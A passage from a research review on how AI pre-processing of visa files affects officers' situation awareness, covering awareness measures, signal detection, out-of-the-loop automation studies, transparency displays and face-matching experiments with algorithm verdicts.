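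Self-ratings have done worse. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART and the two question techniques, though some found moderate correlations. Moens and colleagues report one explanation, that people asked to rate their awareness rate their workload and confidence instead. People who have just succeeded at a task may also rate their awareness too highly. And an officer can't rate their knowledge of something they don't know exists, such as the Jordanian stamps in the accounts clerk's passport.

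An officer's confidence in each answer is still worth recording, because an officer who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to reopen the letter. QUASA, a variant of SAGAT, records both the answer and the confidence. In one study that used QUASA, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but got fewer of them right.

### What officers look at and what they find

Researchers can also observe officers without asking them anything. An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed studies that compared such recordings with direct measures of awareness. Ten of the studies used SAGAT or a variant, and four of those found a significant correlation with at least one eye-movement measure. Eye movements are evidence of Level 1 at most, since an officer can look at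 a salary of 1,100 without connecting it to anything. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested whether recordings of brain activity could measure awareness without stopping the task, but few agencies would probably be able to use this method with their caseworkers.

A log of which source pages an officer opened takes much less effort to collect, and it is better evidence that an officer didn't know something than that they did. If an officer approved the clerk's file without opening the passport scan, and no summary or flag mentioned Jordan, the officer almost certainly didn't know about the stamps. The order of events can also help, since an officer who opened the bank statement only after recording a refusal did not use it to decide.

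Planted errors can also test comprehension. A trainer puts a file with a known fault among the others and sees whether the officer finds it. The result depends heavily on the kind of fault. An officer can spot a misaligned digit by looking closely, but has to compare two documents to notice a card payment made at home while the clerk was in Jordan. If the officer doesn't report the payment, the trainer would need to ask afterwards whether they overlooked it, overlooked the passport stamps, or saw both and assumed that a relative had used the card.

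### Recognising a forgery and being willing to say so

Counting the planted forgeries an officer finds has another weakness, because an officer who called every document forged would find them all. Signal detection theory addresses this with two rates. The hit rate is the share of forged documents the officer calls forged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine documents the officer calls forged. Together they give the officer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell forged from genuine, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before calling a document forged.

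Suppose three officers each check 100 forged and 100 genuine bank statements:

| Officer | Forged statements called forged | Genuine statements called forged | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last two columns are calculated from the z-score of each rate, which is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. The z-score is about 1 for 84%, 0 for 50%, and about −2.05 for 2%. Sensitivity is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, so officer B's is 0 − (−2.05), or about 2.1. The criterion is half the sum of the two z-scores with the sign reversed. A positive criterion means the officer is reluctant to call anything forged.

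Officer B finds far fewer forgeries than A but is just as good at recognising them, so sending B on a forgery course would address the wrong problem. Officer C finds more forgeries than B but is much worse at telling forged statements from genuine ones, and would wrongly reject 31 genuine statements in every hundred.

Pre-processing could affect an officer's sensitivity or criterion. If officers stop examining unflagged documents closely, their sensitivity falls. If they examine them as closely as before but accept doubtful ones because the AI raised no flag, their criterion rises. Officers would find fewer forgeries in either case, but better instructions might correct the criterion without improving sensitivity much.

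The calculation assumes that the evidence for forged and genuine documents follows two normal curves of equal width, which may not be true of bank statements. It also needs many test documents, because with ten planted forgeries the difference between finding five and finding seven could easily be luck.

### Accuracy with the AI switched on

In the invented office with 10,000 files, the AI flagged 180 of the 200 forged files and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. An officer who treated every flagged file as forged and every other file as sound, without opening any of them, would be right 94.9% of the time. An officer who treated every file as sound would be right 98% of the time. A high score with the AI switched on may therefore come from the officer, from the AI or from the rarity of forgeries.

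Testing officers with the AI switched off measures their unaided skill. But people may read a file differently when the AI hasn't processed it first, so the test doesn't show how much they take in when it has. To measure that, researchers need to ask officers questions while they use the AI, or watch what they do with files that the AI got wrong.

Even when researchers measure awareness separately, it is only loosely related to performance. Endsley's meta-analysis, first published online in 2019, found an average correlation of 0.46 between SAGAT scores and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, pointed out that she had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. They averaged all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers she had used, which covered SAGAT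 and other measures, and got 0.29. At that correlation, differences in awareness account for about 8% of the differences in performance.

Endsley also gave a paper the top score for predicting performance if at least one of its results was significant, however many others it reported. This probably weakens the count of 47 supportive studies that the National Academies cite. Still, awareness and performance do seem to be linked. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate link between them.

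### Questions for one visa file

A test in the style of SAGAT could use the accounts clerk's file, in the version where the camera flash bleached out one page of her passport. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* gives some requirements for the questions: they should be clear, ask only about things that matter to the person's awareness, and have answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. The officer would read the pre-processed file until the screen went blank, and then answer questions such as these:

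| What the question tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Which employer signed the letter? | The company on the letterhead |
| Level 2 | Which two documents disagree about the applicant's income? | The letter (1,100) and the bank statement (550) |
| Level 3 | Which ground for approval fails if the employer denies the letter? | That she has a job to return to |
| Awareness of the AI | Which page did the AI fail to read? | The bleached passport page |

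The Level 1 question may be too easy, because the AI has probably extracted the employer's name and the officer could know it without opening the letter. Asking about some facts that appear in the AI's summary and some that don't would be more informative. An officer who knows the salary but not the dates of the clerk's leave, which the summary left out, has probably read only the summary.

The Level 2 question reveals that two documents disagree. Asking "Do any documents disagree about her income, and if so, which?" is better, provided the test also includes files in which all the documents agree. The question about the AI needs the same change. That question is worth asking because an officer could answer the other three correctly without knowing that a page was unreadable.

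The Level 3 answer is open to dispute. The letter also supports the claim that the clerk can afford the trip, but her bank balance might be enough on its own. Experienced officers would have to agree on the answer beforehand, and if they couldn't, the agency should drop the question. An officer might also work out the answer only when asked, which would show that they can project, but not that they had done so before the screen went blank.

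An agency can learn little about an officer's awareness from four questions about one file, so it would need more questions and many files. It would also have to choose the files at random, because officers who know that a quiz is coming will read to prepare for it.

Moens and colleagues list many groups whose awareness researchers have measured, including nurses, pilots, drivers, submariners and cybersecurity staff, but none whose job is to check documents. There seems to be no published study using questions like these with visa, passport or benefits officers, though a thorough search might find one.

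## Laboratory studies of automation and awareness

Researchers have long studied people who monitor automated driving, flying and process control. When the automation fails, these people tend to notice later or take over less well than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, where the "loop" is the cycle of reading the instruments, acting, and seeing what the action changes.

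In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued that designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but then depend on those operators for everything they couldn't automate, including noticing when the automation goes wrong. People are badly suited to that job. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that had found that even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. She also noted that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, a kind of preparation that an officer skips by opening a file at the flagged passage.

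In 2017 Endsley generalized the argument into what she called the automation conundrum. As the National Academies quote her, the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know critical information and to be able to take over. Reliable automation can still be better overall. In the invented office with 10,000 files, even the inattentive officer found more forgeries with the AI than an officer without it, until the AI got worse.

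### Three explanations

The National Academies give three causes of the out-of-the-loop problem, and they call for different remedies.

One way automation can reduce awareness is through poor monitoring, which depends on vigilance and on how much people trust the system. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system looked after the engine gauges. Participants whose automation was equally reliable throughout noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. But people noticed failures well when watching the automation was their only task. This makes simple inattention an unlikely explanation. People seem to have moved their attention to the other tasks that needed it, which for an officer would be the rest of the queue.

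Another cause is poor feedback. An automated system may do something the operator didn't intend without making this obvious. SA Technologies lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Even an alert monitor can miss an error like that. Similarly, in document processing, an extracted balance looks the same on the screen whether the AI read it from a clean statement or guessed it from a smudged one.

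The remaining cause is passive processing. Someone who watches a computer choose a route can look at the map without working out how the roads, the traffic and the destination fit together, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves. Better alarms would help with poor monitoring and better displays with poor feedback, but neither would necessarily make a passive person work through the problem.

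### Which part of awareness suffers

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tried to separate these explanations in an experiment on car navigation. Participants chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. There were five levels of automation:

- The participant decided alone.
- The system recommended a route, and the participant decided.
- The system decided but needed the participant's consent.
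- The system decided and went ahead unless the participant vetoed it.
- The system did everything.

When the expert system failed and the participants had to navigate by themselves, those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had never had the system. Low awareness was associated with slow decisions. Participants who had kept some control over the decision lost less awareness.

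Questions about the situation showed that the loss was at Level 2. Participants who had used automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant for their route. This pattern fits the third explanation best, because participants who had stopped watching, or whose display had left out information, should have done worse on the Level 1 questions too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

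For document work, this may be the most useful result from these studies, because an officer with the same gap in understanding would pass a superficial check. Such an officer could correctly give the salary in the letter, the monthly credits and the closing balance from the accounts clerk's visa file without having worked out that half pay during her stay in Jordan would explain the difference. The navigation task also resembles casework more than flying does, since participants made choices based on information on a screen. However, it was more limited than casework, with clear goals and no applicants trying to deceive anyone.

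Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divided the work more finely, into monitoring a display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty participants had to remove moving targets from a screen before the targets collided or reached the centre. The researchers tested different ways of dividing the four functions between person and computer, and the automation failed from time to time.

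Automating the last function, carrying out the choice, improved performance most while the automation worked, but made recovery worse when it failed. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the selection of options improved performance only slightly, but it reduced workload and was associated with higher awareness.

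That last result doesn't fit the idea that more automation always means less awareness. The participants may have used the effort they saved to watch the targets. If so, the effect of pre-processing on an officer would depend partly on how the officer uses the saved time. An officer who saves ten minutes on typing in bank balances could use them to compare the letter with the statement, but is more likely to move on to the next file if the office measures files per hour.

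The problem with joint option generation is also relevant to officers, because a language model that lists possible explanations for a salary gap invites the officer to share the work of generating options. Comparing two lists takes time, and the targets in Endsley and Kaber's task kept moving. The experiment doesn't show whether the problem would disappear for an officer, who has more time, or whether the AI's list would replace the officer's own.

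### Where a flag belongs

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four stages at which a system can take over part of a task, and most later research uses them. Applied to the visa file, they look like this:

| Stage | What the AI might do | What remains for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Extract the salary and the monthly credits, or highlight them | See whether they agree and what that means |
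| Analysing information | Flag that the letter says 1,100 and the statement says 550 | Find the explanation and choose what to do |
| Deciding | Recommend asking for older statements, or refusing the visa | Accept or reject the recommendation |
| Acting | Send the request or issue the decision | Notice if it was wrong |

The degree of automation can also vary within each stage. When acquiring information, the AI can highlight the salary in the letter or show only the extracted figure, which removes the rest of the letter from view. A summary covers two stages, since the AI selects facts and condenses them into an account of the case.

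Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined stage and level into one scale, the degree of automation. A system has a higher degree if it does more within a stage or takes over a later one. Their meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. A higher degree was also associated with lower situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

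The harms seemed to begin when systems went from analysing information to choosing an action. At first sight this is reassuring about flags, since a flag about a salary mismatch is analysis and the officer still has to choose what to do. The National Academies committee reached a similar view. It judged that AI is most useful, and least likely to put people out of the loop, when it helps them understand events, particularly by integrating large and varied sets of data. It expected the worst effects from AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it.

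But the stage depends on how officers use the output as well as on what the designers intended. In the invented office, 9,330 of the 10,000 files arrive without a flag, and an officer with a quota may come to treat a missing flag as a recommendation to approve. If so, the AI has moved from analysis to decision for those files without any change in the software. The same happens with flagged files if officers refuse all of them. To find out which side of Onnasch's boundary its system is on, an agency would have to watch officers use it.

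Some researchers reject such scales altogether. According to the National Academies, critics have called them unscientific and too focused on fixed divisions of labour, and object that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley have replied that the scales make it possible to say exactly who does what in a "semi-autonomous" system, and that the division can change during the work. The objection about interchangeability has some force for pre-processing. An AI that extracts a bank balance doesn't fully replace an officer reading the statement, because the officer would also have seen the grocery purchases. It still helps to ask which stage the AI has taken over, as long as nobody assumes that the officer did only what the AI does at that stage.

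### Does the trade-off exist outside the laboratory?

Most of the experiments behind the trade-off used simple tasks and people with little training. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it among licensed nuclear operators, who dealt with events in a full-scale control room simulator with different degrees of automation. The predicted trade-offs did not appear, and they warned against applying the laboratory findings to complex work settings.

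Trained crews might escape the effect for several reasons. They work in teams, so one operator may notice what another has missed. They follow written procedures and practise for failures. They also know the plant well enough to interpret a few readings quickly, whereas a student in a laboratory has no such knowledge to draw on. If this is why the trade-off disappeared, visa officers might be partly protected too. An experienced officer knows the local banks and employers, but usually reads files alone and probably gets much less practice with AI failures than a reactor crew gets with equipment failures.

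Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey (2020) replied that Jamieson and Skraaning had found no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. A broken pump that the automation handles correctly counts as routine performance under the theory, even though it is an emergency for the plant. To test the effect, researchers have to compare people's performance when the automation works and when it fails, at several degrees of automation.

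The dispute doesn't seem to be settled. Licensed crews are scarce and expensive to study, and a small study can easily miss a real effect, so the nuclear result is weak evidence that the trade-off doesn't exist. But it is a good reason to be cautious about the 18 experiments. Predicting how visa officers will react to a failing AI from how students reacted to one takes a larger leap than Jamieson and Skraaning asked of their readers. An agency could test the prediction by comparing how officers handle files the AI got right and files it got wrong, first with flags alone and then with recommendations as well.

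### Giving the task back for a while

If people lose awareness because they stop doing the task, one remedy is to have them do it now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with a flight simulation much like the earlier one. Participants steered and managed fuel in three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back to the automation. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly had to take over. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

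All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that had ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures after it than before. The researchers measured detection and didn't ask what participants understood about the engines, so the improvement may reflect better awareness, less trust in the automation, or both.

Ten minutes in ninety is about 11% of the time, so an officer who handles 45 files a day would do five of them without the AI. Most offices could probably manage that, but the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, because it ended after the third session. Participants who took over the engine task worked with the same gauges as the automation and knew what a failure looked like. But an officer who reads five files unaided learns about those five cases, and learns about the AI only if somebody later shows them the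 AI's output for the same files.

In adaptive automation the system decides when to switch, for example after a set time or when performance drops, while in adaptable automation the person decides. According to the National Academies, the few comparisons of the two have generally favoured adaptable automation for workload, performance and preference, but operators can become too busy to make the switch. In a visa office, few officers with a long queue would probably choose to turn off the tool that shortens it, so a schedule set by the agency seems more realistic.

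Researchers have also combined manual periods with different levels of automation, as in the thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. The National Academies report that when Kaber and Endsley (2004) did this, the level of automation mainly affected awareness, while time spent in manual control mainly affected workload. This is a reason not to expect unaided files to improve awareness much. They might keep officers alert to the AI's mistakes without changing how well they understand the pre-processed files that make up the other 89% of their day.

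### Showing what the system is doing

Displays can address the lack of feedback. The best-known scheme is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model (SAT), which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It applies Endsley's three levels to what a system should reveal about itself. Level 1 covers the system's goals and current actions, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 the outcome it predicts and how uncertain the prediction is. Sanneman and Shah (2022) make a similar division for explainable AI (AI that gives people reasons for its output). They say a person should be able to find out what the AI did, why it did it, and what it would do next or under different conditions. They also propose testing explanations with questions modelled on SAGAT.

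A transparent flag in the clerk's file could show that the AI compared the letter with the bank statement but couldn't read one passport page. It could also show that the AI raised the flag because the salary was double the credits, and that it can't predict whether older statements would remove the mismatch. Most of this would fit in three lines.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the SAT levels with people who planned missions for unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended plans, some of them wrong, and participants accepted or rejected each recommendation. The National Academies give the results of adding information step by step:

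| Information added to the display | Correct acceptance of good advice | Correct rejection of bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 11% better | 12% better |
| Its predictions and uncertainty | 2% better | 14% better |

These figures measure accuracy. Participants improved both at accepting good advice and at rejecting bad advice, which suggests that their sensitivity increased and not just that their criterion changed.

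According to the National Academies, Wickens and colleagues also found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop performance in a 2022 review of 15 studies, and two studies by Selkowitz and colleagues found that adding predictions improved awareness itself. The effects on workload and trust are less consistent. Some experiments found that information about uncertainty made the work harder, while others did not, and too much information was sometimes harmful. The information displayed also varied so widely across studies that the committee couldn't say which kind was most valuable.

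A more serious limit is that transparency, as the committee notes, only helps once a person's attention is on the AI. An officer who opens a flagged file has a reason to read the three lines under the flag. An officer who passes an unflagged file after twenty seconds will not read a note about an unreadable passport page unless it interrupts them, which would make the note a flag too. Transparency should therefore help more against commission errors than against omission errors, although the experiments with unmanned vehicles didn't test this.

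### Seeing the sources behind the advice

A display can also show the information that the AI used without explaining the AI. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022) with 90 people online who had to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. All participants saw six charts about the planned descent. Some also saw the conditions behind the plan, such as dust storms and the positions of satellites, and some of this group had to answer simple questions about those conditions. Each participant made a decision, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their mind.

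Before they saw the AI's verdict, participants without the background information agreed with it in roughly 60% to 85% of cases, and those with the information agreed in 80% to 95%. After the verdict, average agreement was about 90% in all three groups, because the less informed participants had switched to the AI's answer. A manager who looked only at the final decisions would have thought the groups were doing equally well.

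The AI in this experiment was always right, which limits what the result can show. The researchers used agreement with the AI as a rough measure of shared awareness, but because the AI never erred, agreement was the same as accuracy. Switching was also always correct. People who switch because they lack the information would probably also switch when the AI is wrong, but this study could not test that.

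Some participants had to mark each of the six descent charts as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe" before deciding, and this made no significant difference. This matters for screen design because agencies often respond to worries about inattention by adding tick boxes. The change that helped in this experiment was giving people information they would not otherwise have had.

Later work from the same laboratory used an AI that was often wrong. In Narayanan and Feigh's *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), participants placed food and a generator in a city after a storm. Two AI agents each recommended a location. To avoid overloading participants with information, the agents also merged the maps of flooding and no-go areas into one condensed map, and participants did not get the originals.

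Two agents condensed maps for the participants, much as a summary condenses a file. For half of the participants, the agents' maps were identical, and they were wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks. For the others, the maps conflicted, and in those 6 tasks one of the two was wrong. A conflict at least shows that something is wrong, whereas agreement on a wrong map looks like confirmation. An office that runs a summariser and a fraud detector on the same faulty text extraction would face the same problem, because an officer might mistake the lack of contradiction between them for two independent checks.

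Narayanan and Feigh also told some participants in advance how the agents could come to disagree and how this affected the maps. Participants who weren't told were more vigilant, but those who were told made better decisions over time, were no slower, and reported less effort. They also accepted more of the agents' suggestions without becoming biased towards them, and judged more accurately which agent was more competent when the two conflicted. Explaining how the AI could fail therefore helped more than leaving people generally wary. The study measured decision quality, workload and opinions of the agents, but not whether participants understood the flooded city any better. The same researchers later addressed dependency on AI together with the condensing of information in *Designing for Oversight* (2026).

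### From moving targets to documents

Almost all of these experiments used scripted or rule-based systems, so the age of the older ones matters less than it would for a test of how well an AI reads passports. The difference between the experimental tasks and officers' casework is a greater obstacle to applying the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for human oversight that covers both time-critical decisions and slow, deliberate ones, such as medical or judicial decisions. It distinguishes handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, where a person has to recognise that a particular output is wrong.

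Much of the out-of-the-loop research is about handover, when a person takes over from an automated system. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the expert system stopped working, the participants knew it had, and the researchers timed their decisions afterwards. The participants decided more slowly after the failure, but an agency can learn little about its own risks from this result, because visa officers rarely face that situation and can read the documents when they do.

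Error detection is the officer's daily problem. The AI misses a forged payslip and gives no sign that anything is wrong. Gaube and colleagues write that success then depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the person is capable of detecting it, and whether they can do anything about it. The experiments on engine gauges come closer to the officer's situation, because participants had to notice that the automation had missed something. But they could see the gauge, whereas an officer's bank statement is two clicks away, so the officer has to decide to look before there is anything to notice.

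Officers also get less feedback than participants in a simulation. This would make them slower to correct misplaced trust, so laboratory studies could underestimate the problem for documents. But documents don't change while officers read them, which ought to make the problem smaller. The existing experiments can't establish which effect is stronger.

Passive processing seems the most likely of the three causes to carry over, because it doesn't depend on speed. Reading someone else's conclusion about a salary gap is different from working one out, however much time the person has. The officer's extra time helps only if they use it to work through the documents. Gaube and colleagues describe the temptation not to do so, using the example of an AI that sorts head scans for radiologists. A scan that the system wrongly passes as normal can falsely reassure the radiologist, even though the image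 is available to read.

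## Experiments on identity checks with an algorithm's verdict

Researchers have repeatedly tested one part of document verification, comparing a traveller's face with a passport photo, both with and without an algorithm's help. The task suits experiments because the researcher knows for certain whether two images show the same person (a match) or different people (a mismatch). At a border, a mismatch usually means that an impostor is using somebody else's genuine passport. The experiments below measured accuracy, and some also measured confidence or trust, but none measured situation awareness.

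### Officers on their own

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their desks in the Sydney passport office. When a student walked up with a numbered card, the officer typed in the number and a photo appeared on a laptop for ten seconds. About half the photos showed someone other than the student. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Length of service made no difference to accuracy.

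That test had no comparison group. In a separate test with pairs of photos, 27 officers were about as accurate as 38 students. The officers took much longer over each pair and had a small advantage in only one of the four conditions. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn from experience. Wirth and Carbon (2017), however, found that German passport officers outperformed novices, though those with longer service did worse. Accuracy also varied widely between individuals. Some Sydney officers made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing gives 50%.

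The 14% figure probably makes real checks look better than they are. The photos were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each impostor from a small and varied group of students. Fraud was also common in the test. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Papesh and Goldinger (2014) varied how often mismatches occurred. People missed 25% of the mismatches when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Other researchers have found this low-prevalence effect among professionals too. Impostors at a real border are presumably much rarer than one in ten.

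### What a label does to the answer

A face recognition algorithm converts each of two face images into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the verdict is "same", and otherwise it is "different". The person in charge then has to confirm or overrule the verdict.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, studied this with invented verdicts. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 15 were mismatches. In the first two, the label beside the faces was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers told one group to ignore the labels and another to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows how often the students judged the faces correctly:

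| Instruction and type of pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels, match | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels, mismatch | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels, match | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels, mismatch | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels affected even the students who were trying to ignore them. The last row is the most worrying for border control. When two faces belonged to different people, a correct "different" label hardly improved accuracy compared with no label, but a wrong "same" label lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. A forged payslip in an unflagged file is a similar case, because there too the algorithm has missed the fraud.

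In the third experiment, the students saw wrong labels only in the last 70 pairs, and after each of the first 70 they learned whether their answer was right. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy was lower with them than with right labels, by 25 points on matches and 39 points on mismatches. This resembles the older finding that people notice fewer failures in automation that has been consistently reliable. But each student saw only one mismatch with a wrong label, so the 39-point difference is based on about 30 wrongly labelled answers. An algorithm that is wrong on one pair in five is also a poor model of those now in use.

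An algorithm's labels could cause errors by drawing attention away from the faces, which should make people worse at telling matches from mismatches. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this explanation with 12 pairs of faces in a paper booklet and analysed answers from 343 volunteers. Each pair was labelled "same" in some booklets and "different" in others, so the labels contained no useful information. Volunteers mistook 25% of mismatches for matches when the label said "same", 17% when it said "different" and 19% in booklets without labels.

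The volunteers' sensitivity was about the same in each case, but their criterion shifted. They needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label was "same". This counts against the attention explanation, but the volunteers had unlimited time and both faces in front of them. An officer with a queue might also look less carefully, which this experiment could not detect.

Some booklets attributed the labels to a computer and others to a person. More volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's, but both kinds of label influenced them equally. Distrusting a source, at least by people's own account, seems to do little to reduce its influence on them.

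Labels have more influence when the images are poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the task with 150 people, some of whom saw pairs with a digital mask on one face. Without masks, changing the label from "different" to "same" raised the share of mismatches that people accepted from 16% to 21%. With masks, the share rose from 13% to 33%. People were less accurate with the masks but just as confident, so they apparently didn't realise how much less they could see. In a second study with 497 people, making them aware that the algorithm could be wrong reduced the extra influence. A border or visa officer with a blurred scan or an old photo may face a similar problem, and a notice about the algorithm's error rate would be easy to add.

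### Better with the algorithm, but worse than the algorithm alone

Experiments with random labels can show that a verdict influences people, but not whether a good algorithm helps them. Carragher and Hancock (2023) used verdicts based on a real face recognition network, with a few deliberately added errors, and told participants how accurate the verdicts were. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that the average accuracy of 101 of those participants rose from 75.8% without help to 85.0% with it. The algorithm alone scored 97.6%, so a participant who copied every verdict would have beaten the assisted average by more than 12 points.

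The 2024 study repeated this with 160 new participants, who judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with an aid that was right 95% of the time. On average, they scored 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the aid, again improving but not reaching the aid's own accuracy.

People using an accurate aid can still make errors by accepting its wrong verdicts or overruling its right ones. In the 2024 study, participants with the aid gave an average of about 3.5 wrong answers in 40. The aid was wrong on two of the 40 pairs, and participants accepted an average of about 0.9 of those two verdicts. The other 2.6 or so errors came from overruling right verdicts. Overruling therefore caused about three quarters of the errors, although participants overruled only 7% of the right verdicts and accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

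Which failure matters more depends on the officer's purpose. If it is to get as many answers right as possible, the officer should overrule the aid less. But if it is to catch the aid's mistakes, an officer who accepts nearly half of them is doing badly, even though those mistakes barely affect overall accuracy. The verdict also matters, since overruling a correct "same" delays a genuine traveller, while overruling a correct "different" lets an impostor through.

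Officers working at real gates may be drawn into the second kind of overruling. Fysh and Bindemann cite an estimate by Frontex, the European Union's border agency, that automated gates would wrongly reject 5% to 10% of genuine travellers. If 1 in 1,000 travellers were an impostor, and a gate stopped every impostor along with 5% of genuine travellers, the officer handling the rejections would meet about 50 genuine travellers for each impostor. Howard and colleagues worry that officers in this position will get used to explaining rejections away. The Frontex estimate predates 2018, and a better algorithm would reject fewer genuine travellers, but impostors could still be a small minority of those it stops.

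Researchers usually create an aid's errors by reversing its verdict on the pairs closest to the threshold, which tend to be hard for people too. These experiments may therefore leave out the errors people are best at catching. Real gates, for example, have reportedly accepted a man on a woman's passport, which an officer who looked up would surely notice. Carragher and Hancock also placed errors on pairs that people found easy, but participants with the aid did no better than when the errors were on hard pairs.

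### A similarity score or a bare verdict

Mueller and colleagues wanted conditions closer to a real border. They made only 16 of the 160 face pairs mismatches, chose faces that reflected London's ethnic mix, and recruited London residents. They used a real algorithm's output without adding errors, and it was right on every pair. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

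Participants first judged each pair by themselves on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". They then judged the same pair again with the algorithm's output. For 54 participants, the output was a similarity score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 meant a match. For another 56, it was just "match" or "mismatch".

The score and the verdict improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by about the same amount. The algorithm was right about every pair, but everyone in both groups made mistakes by overruling it at least once. One reason may be that people and algorithms compare faces differently. In a further experiment, 111 people rated how similar the faces in each pair looked, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the algorithm's scores. People may find it hard to defer to a score when the two faces look obviously different to them.

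People who saw only verdicts answered "match" more readily than the others and so missed more of the mismatches. This tendency was already present in the first 40 pairs, and it affected the answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's output for a pair. After a long run of "match" verdicts, people apparently judged the next pair differently even before its verdict appeared. An officer's first impression of a traveller may therefore depend on the algorithm's verdicts on earlier travellers.

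Mueller and colleagues conclude that bare verdicts can bias people, but the rarity of mismatches may be enough to produce the bias. In their further experiment, 111 people who had no algorithm leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group did. If rarity is the cause, the verdict added no bias, and the score removed part of one that people would have had anyway. The comparison is imperfect because those 111 people had already seen every pair once, when they rated its similarity.

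People who saw a score also became much more confident in the algorithm's answer when the score was far from 0.5, and changed their minds less when it was close to 0.5. People who saw only verdicts shifted their confidence equally for clear and close cases, which left them too confident about the pairs on which the algorithm was least certain. In Endsley's terms, a score gives the officer some agent awareness because it shows how certain the AI is about each traveller.

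Mueller and colleagues recommend that users should always see the score. This seems sensible and easy to do, but the evidence for it is weak. Their two groups took part in consecutive experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to a display. Carragher and Hancock found no benefit from adding a score to a verdict, although their participants could answer only "same" or "different", which would hide changes in confidence. Mueller and colleagues also used an algorithm that was never wrong, so they couldn't test whether a score helps people catch mistakes. It should help when the mistake is a close call, but it would make an impostor who is the passport holder's identical twin harder to catch, because the score would be high even though the two are different people.

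### Two, five and ten seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested whether people depend more on an algorithm when they have less time to look. They showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches. Each pair disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered "same" or "different" and rated their confidence, then saw the algorithm's verdict and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

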